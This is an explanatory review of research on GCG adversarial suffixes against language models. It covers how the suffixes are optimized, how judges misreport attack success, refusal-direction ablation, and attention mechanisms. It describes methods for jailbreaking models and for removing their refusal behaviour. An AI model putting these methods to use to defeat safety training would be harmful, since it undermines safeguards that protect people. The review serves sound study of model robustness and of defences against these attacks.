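# Do optimized adversarial prompts reveal how language model safety training fails?

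## How optimized prompts are made, and what would count as an explanation

An optimized prompt is text that a search algorithm, rather than a person, has put together to make a language model produce a chosen output. The best-known kind is the adversarial suffix, a short string that an attacker appends to a request so that the model answers instead of refusing. Most look like gibberish. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method for finding these suffixes, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), and new attacks in 2026 still build on it.

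Optimized prompts clearly defeat refusal in many models, but it is less clear what researchers can learn from them about why refusal fails. That depends on how the search for these prompts works, how researchers decide that an attack has succeeded, and what they count as an explanation.

### How a chat model processes a request

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, producing the reply one token at a time.

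The model computes those probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) describes a token's activation at one layer as the sum of its activation at the layer before, the output of a small network that works on that token alone, and the output of attention. Attention is a weighted sum over the tokens so far, with weights between 0 and 1 that set how much each token contributes. Because attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another, a suffix can only change the reply through attention, and researchers can measure or block that influence.

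The software wraps every user message in a chat template, a set of fixed formatting tokens that mark where the message begins and ends and where the reply starts. In a suffix attack, the order is therefore request, suffix, chat-template tokens, reply. The model computes the first word of its reply from the activation at the last of those template tokens, so anything that influences whether it refuses or complies must first affect that activation.

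Safety training is the fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In plain fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, some of them refusals. In preference optimization, it learns from comparisons between replies to make the preferred ones more likely. Both make an opening such as "I'm sorry" far more likely than "Sure" after a harmful request, and GCG is designed to reverse that shift.

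### The search

GCG starts from a harmful request and a filler suffix, for instance a row of exclamation marks. The attacker also fixes an affirmative target, a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The algorithm then looks for suffix tokens that make this opening as probable as possible. It does so by minimizing a loss:

loss = −log p(target | request + suffix)

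The probability of the whole target is the model's probability for the first target token, times its probability for the second given the first, and so on to the end. A loss of zero would mean that the model is certain to open its reply with the target.

Zou and colleagues give two reasons for targeting the opening of a response instead of the harmful answer itself. A harmful request has many acceptable answers, and a target tied to one answer could not yield a suffix that works on many requests. Their approach relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun. They also saw a risk in targeting only the first word, since a suffix could make "Sure" more likely by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Restating the request in the target guards against this.

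Minimizing the loss is difficult because tokens are discrete. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are 640,000 possible single-token swaps, far too many to try at every step. GCG uses a gradient to choose which ones to try. Each token enters the model as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. Differentiating the loss with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if each vocabulary entry replaced the current token. The estimate is crude because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large change, so the algorithm uses it only to make a shortlist. In the original settings, it keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, draws 512 swaps at random from that pool, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and adopts the swap with the lowest loss. It repeats this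 process for 500 steps.

Here is one such step with invented numbers, a three-token target and only three candidate swaps.

| Suffix | p("Sure") | p("here") | p("is") | p(target) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0080 | 4.83 |
| Swap at position 7 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0040 | 5.52 |
| Swap at position 2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.0144 | 4.24 |
| Swap at position 4 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.0200 | 3.91 |

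If the gradient had ranked the swap at position 7 highest, the exact check would have shown that this swap lowers the target's probability. The algorithm would have taken the swap at position 4, which raises the probability from 0.8% to 2%. The model would still refuse nearly every time. But ten more swaps that each multiplied the probability by 1.4 would raise it to about 58%, and the model would then start its response with "Sure, here is" more often than not.

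To find a universal suffix, meaning one that works on many requests, the attacker searches for a single string that lowers the total loss across several requests. Zou and colleagues did this with 25 requests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, their suffix succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Oddly, suffixes tailored to individual requests succeeded only 56% of the time on the same model.

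The loss measures only the probability of the target, so any string that raises it will do, whether or not the string is meaningful, readable, or exploits a general weakness rather than a quirk of one model. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried adding a term for readability. They used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text, which is very high for GCG's output. As they gave this term more weight, the attack soon did no better than the bare request, though later search methods did produce fluent attacks. Placing the string after the request is also just a convention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, ran the same search with the adversarial tokens before the request. This succeeded more often than the suffix on one Qwen model (60% against 45%)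 and less often on a Mistral model (71% against 94%).

But the search often produces suffixes that do more than the loss requires. Ben-Tov and colleagues optimized 1,200 suffixes for Google's small Gemma2-2B model, each on a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. Many also helped when the researchers wrote the affirmative opening into the reply themselves, even though the loss rewards a suffix only for producing that opening. Such results are a reason to suspect that some suffixes exploit something general about refusal.

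### Deciding whether an attack worked

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the request. A person or program must apply that standard to hundreds of replies, and the choice of judge can outweigh every other influence on the measured rate.

The cheapest judge is phrase matching, in which a program looks for stock refusals and scores every reply without one as a success. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, show how this goes wrong. A model that received a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent replied by warning parents to keep detergent away from them. The warning contained no stock refusal, so phrase matching recorded a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues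 (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured the bias against human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored replies 0.48 too high on average. Their own grader, a language model that follows a rubric, uses the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two run from 0 to 1. An incoherent answer earns as little as a refusal, and the average bias falls to about 0.01.

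Most researchers have since moved to classifiers, which are models fine-tuned to label replies as harmful or not, or to model judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted for a verdict. The benchmark *JailbreakBench* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the classifier HarmBench and 72.0% for the classifier Llama Guard. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a GPT-4 judge with a keyword judge on 100 labelled replies. Both missed 13.2% of the real successes, but the keyword judge counted 53.2% of the failures as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4.

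Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a simple formula for what such errors do to a reported rate. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If the error rates just given carry over, an attack that actually works on 30% of requests would score 29% with the GPT-4 judge and 63% with the keyword judge. An attack that never works would still score 53% with the keyword judge.

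Judges may be especially prone to error on adversarial suffixes. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish confuses the model into hallucinated replies, which judges tend to count as successes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, reports that model judges often go wrong by relying on surface cues such as the word "sure", which GCG optimizes for.

Davis and colleagues ran I-GCG, a refinement of GCG, against Qwen2-7B-Instruct with a bare yes-or-no judge, and changed only which language model did the judging. The reported success rate was 6% with one judge and 88% with another. Not all of this gap is grading error, because the judge also took part in the attack, so each run produced different replies. The gap is still very large for two figures that a reader would take to be the same measurement.

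Studies disagree about how unreliable judges are in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four automated judges against more than 6,000 human labels and found them barely better than chance on average. However, the labels cover only replies that an earlier judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) used 400 labelled replies to five attacks, including GCG, and found that the best of six evaluators matched the human verdict 92.3% of the time. The HarmBench classifier scored 88.3% in Mu's comparison, but between 45% and 58% in the *Coin Flip* audit on two models' replies to unmodified harmful requests. The difference probably lies in the replies, since judges seem to handle clear refusals and clear answers but do badly on ambiguous ones.

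The number of attempts also affects the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack, sampled 50 replies to each at a high randomness setting, and counted a request as answered if any of the 50 passed the judge. The success rate was 83%, partly because some of the requests were barely harmful. A suffix given many attempts should therefore be compared with the bare request given the same number. Because models sometimes comply without any attack, Meade and colleagues report only the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it.

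### Three things a suffix might reveal

Even when a trusted judge confirms that an attack works, the attack could be informative about quite different things, and writers on the subject do not always distinguish them.

An optimized prompt might reveal what its tokens mean to the model. A string that looks like noise to a person could function as an instruction, such as to answer with a list or to treat the request as fiction. If so, ordinary words with the same supposed meaning should have much the same effect.

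An optimized prompt might reveal what changes inside the model between request and reply. For example, the suffix could draw attention away from the request or suppress the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction stops a model from refusing. An explanation based on such internal changes can be correct even if the suffix's tokens are meaningless.

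Optimized prompts might also reveal what in training left a model vulnerable. Meade and colleagues found that models trained by plain fine-tuning refuse harmful requests when asked directly but comply easily when an adversarial suffix is added, while preference-optimized models are far more resistant, even to suffixes optimized on them. This suggests that the kind of safety training matters, but it explains little about why any particular suffix works. The kind of training may not account for the whole difference, because several of the more resistant models had also gone through extensive human red-teaming, in which testers attack a model by hand so that its developers can fix what they find.

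Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. A researcher could trace exactly how a suffix overwhelms the chat-template tokens and still not know why safety training did not prevent it.

### Five tests

An attack is diagnostic if it is evidence about why refusal failed, over and above the fact that it failed. Five tests help to decide:

1. The attack differs from matched control text.
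2. The internal change that goes with it is a cause of the compliance.
3. Independent searches converge on it.
4. It predicts failures on other inputs or other models.
5. It guides a repair.

The study by Ben-Tov and colleagues is a useful worked case, with the caution that most of its analysis concerns one small model.

The researchers measured how much of the attention output at the last chat-template token came from the suffix. A high figure for GCG suffixes would prove little on its own, because any odd string at the end of a message might produce one. As controls, they ran the same measurement on random characters, irrelevant sentences, formatting directives, instructions to begin with a greeting and handwritten jailbreaks. GCG suffixes contributed more than one and a half times as much as these other kinds of text. The researchers also included GCG suffixes that had failed, perhaps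 the most useful control, because failed and successful suffixes share their length, their strangeness and the algorithm that produced them.

A difference between attacks and controls may still be a by-product of the attack, so researchers test whether it matters by intervening in the model's computation. In a knockout, they block part of the computation. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and cut the attention running from the suffix to the chat-template tokens, and the attacks almost always failed. In patching, researchers copy part of one run into another. Ben-Tov and colleagues copied the attention outputs at the chat-template tokens from a successful attack into a failed one on the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Observing attention without intervening is less reliable. Eddoubi and colleagues found that when the adversarial tokens come before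 the request, attention at most layers stays on the request, yet the attack still works.

Convergence matters because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of 20 tokens, and a single success among them could be an accident. Accident becomes less plausible if separate searches keep finding strings with the same meaning or the same internal effect. Across 350 suffixes, Ben-Tov and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.55) between how strongly a suffix dominated the last chat-template token at one layer and how universal it was. However, all 350 came from one algorithm attacking one model. Searches that share a loss and a starting string could agree for reasons that have more to do with the search than with refusal, so agreement between different algorithms would be stronger evidence.

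To pass the prediction test, a proposed explanation should let us predict where attacks will succeed. Showing that a suffix works on new requests demonstrates its universality, but doesn't require understanding why it works. Ben-Tov and colleagues come closer to passing the test, because they could measure a suffix's dominance on a single request without generating a reply, and the measure still tracked universality when they used only cases that ended in refusal. Predicting success on other models is harder, because Meade and colleagues found that transfer among 13 open models was inconsistent.

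Repair can also test a diagnosis. Acting on theirs, Ben-Tov and colleagues picked out the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the chat-template tokens and shrank them to a tenth of their size. On a test set of GCG prompts, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2, to 16% on a Qwen model and to 24% on a Llama model, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by about two percentage points at most. But a defence can work without confirming any diagnosis. Jain and colleagues stopped practically every standard GCG string with a filter that rejects high-perplexity text, which also flagged roughly one ordinary prompt in ten, and the filter doesn't depend on any theory of refusal. A repair supports a diagnosis when it acts on the supposed cause and also stops attacks that share the cause but look nothing like the original string.

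## The view that suffixes expose how refusal is computed

GCG searches for the string that most increases the probability of a compliant opening, without assuming anything about how refusal works. If the strings it finds keep interfering with the same few steps of the model's computation, those steps probably determine whether the model refuses. Researchers can then study them by observing what a suffix changes there.

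Most proponents of this view are interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Their argument starts with ordinary refusal, because showing that a suffix disrupts the refusal mechanism requires some idea of what that mechanism is.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the chat-template tokens that follow the user's message. For every layer and every one of those token positions, they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted:

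r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

Individual instructions differ in topic, length and wording. Averaging over many of them removes most of this variation, leaving in r what the harmful instructions share and the harmless ones lack.

The subtraction gives one candidate vector per layer and position. The researchers tested the candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and chose the one whose removal most reduced refusal. Adding it also had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where removing a vector might only block words such as "I" that typically begin a refusal. In nine of the 13 models, the chosen vector came from the last template token.

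To remove the direction, the researchers first scale r to length 1, which gives r̂, and then change every activation x, at every layer and token, to

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far the activation x points along the refusal direction. Subtracting that multiple of r̂ from x makes the dot product zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r̂ unchanged. Adding the direction is simpler, since the researchers just add r to the activations at the one layer it came from.

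Both interventions had large effects on requests not used to choose the vector. In Llama-3-8B, removing the vector cut the share of replies containing a stock refusal from 95% to 1%, and the share that a safety classifier rated safe from 97% to 15%. Adding it made models refuse innocent requests. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

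Removal also does little other damage. Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average, although scores on a truthfulness test dropped in all 13 models, by between one and six percentage points. The altered Llama-3-8B could still write a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for it, so removal does not simply delete a phrase.

Arditi and colleagues conclude that this one direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their own results cast some doubt on whether it is necessary. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B answered 79.9% of the requests in a standard test set when it had no system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before a conversation), but only 22.6% with Llama's default system prompt, which tells the model to be safe. Qwen-7B answered well over 70% with or without a system prompt. In the Llama-2 family, something other than this direction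 can apparently still produce a refusal.

It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They found that it responds to harmful prompts in much the same way in base models, which have had no chat or safety training. Safety training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusal rather than creating a new one.

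Later work has mostly supported the basic finding. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports mapping the refusal direction from one model architecture into another. Removing the mapped direction raised attack success as much as removing the second model's own direction, but removing a random direction mapped the same way did not. How well a single direction captures refusal depends partly on training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread the signal over more dimensions and make removal less effective.

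### One suffix and eight attention heads

After finding the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues measured how an adversarial suffix affects it. They used Qwen-1.8B, the smallest of their models, and 128 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They ran each request alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. At every layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

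The similarity was high for the bare requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level seen for 128 harmless requests.

This result alone is weaker evidence than it looks. If the direction controls refusal, any attack that stops the model from refusing in the usual way should leave activation along that direction low, however the attack works. Finding out how the suffix lowers that activation would be more informative.

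Each layer's attention consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights, and the layer adds up their outputs. Arditi and colleagues measured how much each head contributes to the refusal direction by projecting its output onto that direction, then picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix in place, their attention moved to the suffix and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped sharply. Random suffixes had no comparable effect.

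On this view, a few attention heads detect harmful content in the request and write a refusal signal at the end of the prompt. The suffix draws their attention away from that content, so they write much less of the signal and the model complies.

This account is based on one suffix and one model. The researchers generated 100 suffixes of 20 tokens, each optimized for a single request, and found one that worked across a wide range of requests. They wanted to study more suffixes and models but had trouble finding suffixes that were universal and also transferred. The suffix they analysed was therefore exceptional, and the other 99 may have worked differently or hardly at all. They also observed the eight heads without intervening on them, so they did not establish whether the shift in attention caused the drop. The shift can't be the only way to break refusal, because Eddoubi and colleagues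 found attacks that work while most layers keep attending to the request.

A much larger sample now exists. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, for four models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. That made 10,000 suffixes per model. For each suffix and request they computed a "push":

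push = (activation without suffix · r) − (activation with suffix · r)

The suffixes that worked on requests other than their own were mainly those that moved the activation a long way against the refusal direction. Movement perpendicular to that direction mattered less, and its importance varied by model. The suppression that Arditi and colleagues saw with one suffix therefore also occurs with others, at least those that generalize.

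It is more doubtful that suppressing the refusal direction fully explains how suffixes work, and the best evidence against this is a comparison in the original study. With default system prompts, removing the direction from Qwen-7B got 79.2% of the test requests answered, and GCG suffixes tailored to each request got 79.5% answered. On Llama-2-70B, the figures were 4.4% for removal and 36% for GCG. A suffix that worked only by suppressing the direction could hardly do better than removing it, so suffixes must also be doing something else on the Llama-2 models.

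### Tracing the route from suffix to reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues started from the suffix and investigated which path its influence takes. They also had more than a thousand suffixes of very different strength, which the earlier analysis lacked.

Attention can carry information from the suffix to the reply through the chat-template tokens, or directly as the model generates the reply. The knockout that stopped almost every attack cut only the route through the template tokens.

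Part of that result was inevitable, because attention in these models only reaches back to earlier tokens, so the request, which comes before the suffix, is processed without any information from it. If the cut between suffix and template is complete, the model computes the first word of its reply almost as if the suffix were absent, and it will usually begin to refuse. The knockout also shows that the attack does not recover afterwards, even though the rest of the reply can still attend directly to the suffix.

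The patching experiment, which used 300 pairs of attacks, is better evidence of what is sufficient. Copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful attack to the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Copying them at every layer nearly guarantees the first word of the reply, but not the rest, because the failed suffix is still in the context and the model could return to refusing at any point. It mostly continues to comply, so whatever the successful suffix contributed must fit into the attention outputs at a few token positions.

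That narrows the search for a mechanism but still does not identify what in those outputs matters.

### More than a forced opening

Perhaps the suffix only makes the model write "Sure, here is", and a model that has written those words tends to keep complying. The template tokens would then matter only because the model computes its first word there, and the suffix would reveal nothing about refusal beyond the weakness that Zou and colleagues exploited when they chose their target. This is plausible because safety training may act mostly on the first few words of a reply.

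But many of the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues tested still got more requests answered when the researchers had already written that opening into the reply. If the opening alone got 30 out of 100 requests answered, adding a suffix that only produced the opening would leave the figure at 30.

So those suffixes affect something that still matters after the first words, and the natural candidate is refusal. A model that starts with "Sure, here is" can still change course a sentence later, and a suffix that keeps the refusal signal low would make this less likely. But the test doesn't single out that explanation, since a suffix might also help by making the model more inclined to follow instructions of any kind. The result covers many suffixes rather than all of them, so some may only force an opening, in which case GCG finds at least two kinds of string with the same loss.

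The opening of the model's response still plays a large part in ordinary attacks. In *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), removing the components most responsible for a suffix attack's success made the model avoid "Sure" and produce tokens that led into a refusal.

### How far a suffix dominates

If suffixes act through the template tokens, stronger suffixes ought to have more influence there. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this with a dominance score. Attention's output at a token is a sum of vectors, one from each earlier token, so it splits exactly into a part from the suffix, a part from the request and a part from everything else. Call the total a and the part from one group of tokens a_T. The score for that group is

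dominance = (a_T · a) / (a · a)

The numerator measures how far the group's part extends in the direction of the total, and dividing by the denominator makes the scores of all groups add up to 1. The following example uses invented two-dimensional vectors, although real ones have thousands of dimensions.

| Source of the output | Vector | Dot product with the total | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
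| Suffix | (2.7, 0.6) | 8.7 | 0.87 |
| Request | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Everything else | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 10 | 1.00 |

For the suffix, the dot product is 2.7 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.7, and dividing by 3² + 1² = 10 gives a score of 0.87. This score is more reliable than the attention weights because a token can receive a large weight and still contribute a vector close to zero.

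GCG suffixes scored well above handwritten jailbreaks on this measure, yet handwritten jailbreaks can also defeat refusal. Refusal can therefore fail without extreme dominance, which looks like a feature of how GCG in particular defeats it. Conclusions drawn from GCG suffixes may not apply to refusal in general.

Dominance also helps explain why some suffixes are universal. In the example, the request supplies only 5% of the output. Replacing it with a different harmful request would change little, so a suffix that works on one should work on the other. If the suffix supplied 40% and the request 50%, success would depend much more on the request.

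The data fit this idea moderately well. The correlation of 0.55 between dominance and universality is usually read as accounting for about 30% of the variation, which leaves most of the differences between suffixes unexplained. A third factor could also produce the correlation. For example, a search that happened to go well might yield suffixes that are both dominant and universal without one property causing the other.

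Interventions make that less likely. When Ben-Tov and colleagues used their finding to guide the search, universality rose, up to fivefold in some cases, without extra computation. Their repair, which shrank the strongest attention links to the template tokens, supports the same conclusion. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* reports a similar pattern for attention sinks, tokens that receive disproportionate attention from the tokens after them. Suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and amplifying their influence raised attack success by up to 276%, while weakening it cut success by up to 84%.

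### What the suffix writes

The dominance score measures how much of the output comes from the suffix, but not what that output does. Reversing every sign in the table changes the total to (−3, −1) and the suffix's part to (−2.7, −0.6), but leaves the suffix's dominance at 0.87. Yet if the refusal direction were the first axis, the original suffix would push the model strongly towards refusing, and the reversed one would push it just as strongly away.

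It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each token separately after attention. These could amplify or cancel the suffix's contribution. A dominance of 0.87 is the suffix's share of attention's output at one layer, and its share of the final activation could be quite different.

Ball and colleagues' measurement fills part of this gap because it tracks the activation's movement along the refusal direction, whichever components cause it. The sink study also traces its effect to the refusal direction. Together, the results suggest that a strong suffix supplies most of the attention output at the end of the prompt, and that this output moves the activation away from refusal. No single study establishes every step, and the most detailed tracing comes from models with only about two billion parameters.

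Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, looked at a wider range of directions in models of eight to nine billion parameters. They found 1,036 directions by having language models write matched stories about a concept and its opposite, such as honesty and deception, and taking the difference between the average activations. They ran a faster version of GCG on three models and compared the activation at the last template token with and without the suffix.

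The largest shifts were towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets, and they were present before the model had written anything. These shifts may not directly show what the suffix does, because the researchers chose their concepts for relevance to AI safety, so whichever concept moved most was likely to have a safety-related name. The researchers also warn that a strong reading on one direction can come from another direction correlated with it.

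Their steering experiment is better evidence. They pushed the activations back against the shifted directions and scored the replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT. As a control, they pushed the activations along random directions.

| Model | Attack alone | Pushed along random directions | Pushed against the shifted directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

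On Qwen, random pushes accounted for about a third of the improvement, so part of the effect comes from disturbing a fragile attack in any way. On Llama, random pushes did almost nothing, but the attack kept more than half of its score under the targeted ones. The shifted directions evidently matter in both models, but in Llama they are far from the whole cause. Steering hardly affected harmless requests; the models refused at most 0.6% of them.

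### What the suffix leaves intact

The explanation so far is that the suffix suppresses a signal that the request is harmful. An earlier result seems to contradict this. Arditi and colleagues note that a 2023 study of models' internal representations, led by the GCG paper's lead author, found that adversarial suffixes do not significantly change how a model represents harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the model represents harmfulness separately from refusal. A suffix could then block refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

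Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, offer evidence for such a split in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They collected requests that the model refused in plain form but answered under attack. About 10,000 attack attempts yielded only 378 such pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3. They measured how much each attention head in the early and middle layers contributed to the refusal direction on harmless requests, harmful requests and the attacked versions of the harmful requests.

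In Llama-3, the attacks suppressed 21 of the 416 heads examined, most of them in the first four layers. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more under attack, and 80 responded to harmful requests about equally with or without an attack. Llama-2 showed a similar pattern. Yin and colleagues broke the contributions down by input token and found that the suppressed heads and the strengthened heads responded to the words of the harmful request in much the same way. The two groups differed because the attack's own tokens lowered the output of the first and raised that of the second.

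The researchers then imitated the attack on plain harmful requests by pushing the suppressed heads' outputs against the refusal direction. Doing this to just eight heads raised the attack success rate from about zero to 95% on Llama-3 and 82% on Llama-2. Doing it to all the suppressed heads raised the rates to 99.5% and 84%, while doing it to randomly chosen heads raised them to only 4% and 10%.

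This resembles the finding about eight heads in Qwen-1.8B, but adds the intervention that was missing there. It shows that suppressing these heads can cause a failure, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that real attacks work only in this way. Their attacks also mixed GCG with readable and many-example jailbreaks, so the results describe successful attacks in general better than suffixes in particular. In *Circuit Discovery*, the most important components in the suffix attacks attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix all at once, which complicates any simple account of diverted attention.

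It is harder to judge how much of the safety signal survives. The figures Yin and colleagues give can be divided to show that, under attack, average activation along the refusal direction in the middle layers was 56% of its normal level in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. But these are averages of absolute values, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes for it.

Their detector gives clearer evidence. Without further training, it uses the internal activations that best separate harmful from harmless requests, and flags a request when those activations are high. On one benchmark of adversarial prompts, Gemma-2B's refusals scored only 0.27 out of 1 at separating harmful from harmless requests, while the detector scored 0.98 using the same model's activations. The model therefore still contained the information that a request was harmful when it complied.

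## The view that suffix tokens carry meaning the model has learned

The mechanism described so far could operate even if the suffix's tokens meant nothing to the model. Some researchers think that training taught the model to associate these odd tokens with some content, and that the suffix works because of that content.

If suffix tokens do carry meaning the model has learned, it would be worth working out what suffixes mean. If one meant something like "answer as a numbered tutorial", developers could check whether ordinary requests for numbered tutorials also weaken refusal.

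### An experiment on images

The idea comes from research on image classifiers. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat, and many researchers regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the changes contain patterns that really help tell cats from dogs, even though people don't use them.

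To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that a trained classifier put it in the wrong class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set would look mislabelled, because an altered dog labelled "cat" still looks like a dog. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It did far better than chance, which it should not have done if the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned class.

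Text that looks like noise to a person can also be informative about the data a model learned from. The experiment is harder to repeat with text because nobody knows what ordinary text a suffix should correspond to, whereas an altered image has a target class with real members to test against. Researchers working on language have mostly started with ordinary text instead and searched for gibberish that has the same effect.

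### Prompts with unreadable twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, did this with GCG's search. They took an ordinary prompt, had a model write 100 replies to it, and searched for a different prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured how far the new prompt p still differed from the original p* with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which they estimated from the sampled replies:

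divergence = average of [log p(reply | p*) − log p(reply | p)]

The true divergence is zero when both prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of replies.

One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4, which saw only the replies and had to guess the prompt, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" The guess scored 16.3. The search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect" that scored 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical reply was about 80 times less probable under the garbled string than under the original, and about 12 million times less probable under GPT-4's fluent question. (Small differences at each token multiply over a long reply.)

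Across 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess produced a garbled twin closer to the original than the guess was in 92% of cases. Surviving fragments, such as "cation of stars", probably come from the guess. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4. The twins from searches that started with the guess also worked on models not used in the search. GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the top rating to 75 of 100 twins on Gemini Pro and 62 on GPT-4 itself, but only 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

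The strange tokens in the twins affected the model's replies, not just the recognizable fragments. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens one at a time with a placeholder for unknown text, which generally changed the replies more for the twins than for the original prompts.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that made a model produce a particular continuation of a Wikipedia sentence, and analysed 208 of them for one model, Pythia-6.9B. Roughly a fifth of the tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. The search has to fill all ten positions, so some tokens are probably there only to fill a position.

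They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the training data. Some tokens were fillers, which hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, though deleting them changed the output. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, which tended to be related in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran". This is the best evidence that parts of an optimized prompt have meaning in something like the ordinary sense. It also helps explain the discouraging result of the placeholder test, since a token that a placeholder can't replace may still have dozens of acceptable substitutes.

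The last token was a special case, since almost any replacement for it ruined the continuation. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside these prompts never occurred in the model's training data, but the pair of the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common as pairs in normal text. The prompt therefore ends with a token that naturally leads into the desired output. A jailbreak suffix can't lead into the reply as directly, because the chat-template tokens come between its last token and the reply.

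*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, makes the twins look less like scrambled language. The researchers optimized prompts on 17 open models and on a small story-writing model with a vocabulary of whole words, then removed each token in turn to see which mattered most. In both optimized and ordinary prompts, the most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns made up the largest share of tokens overall.

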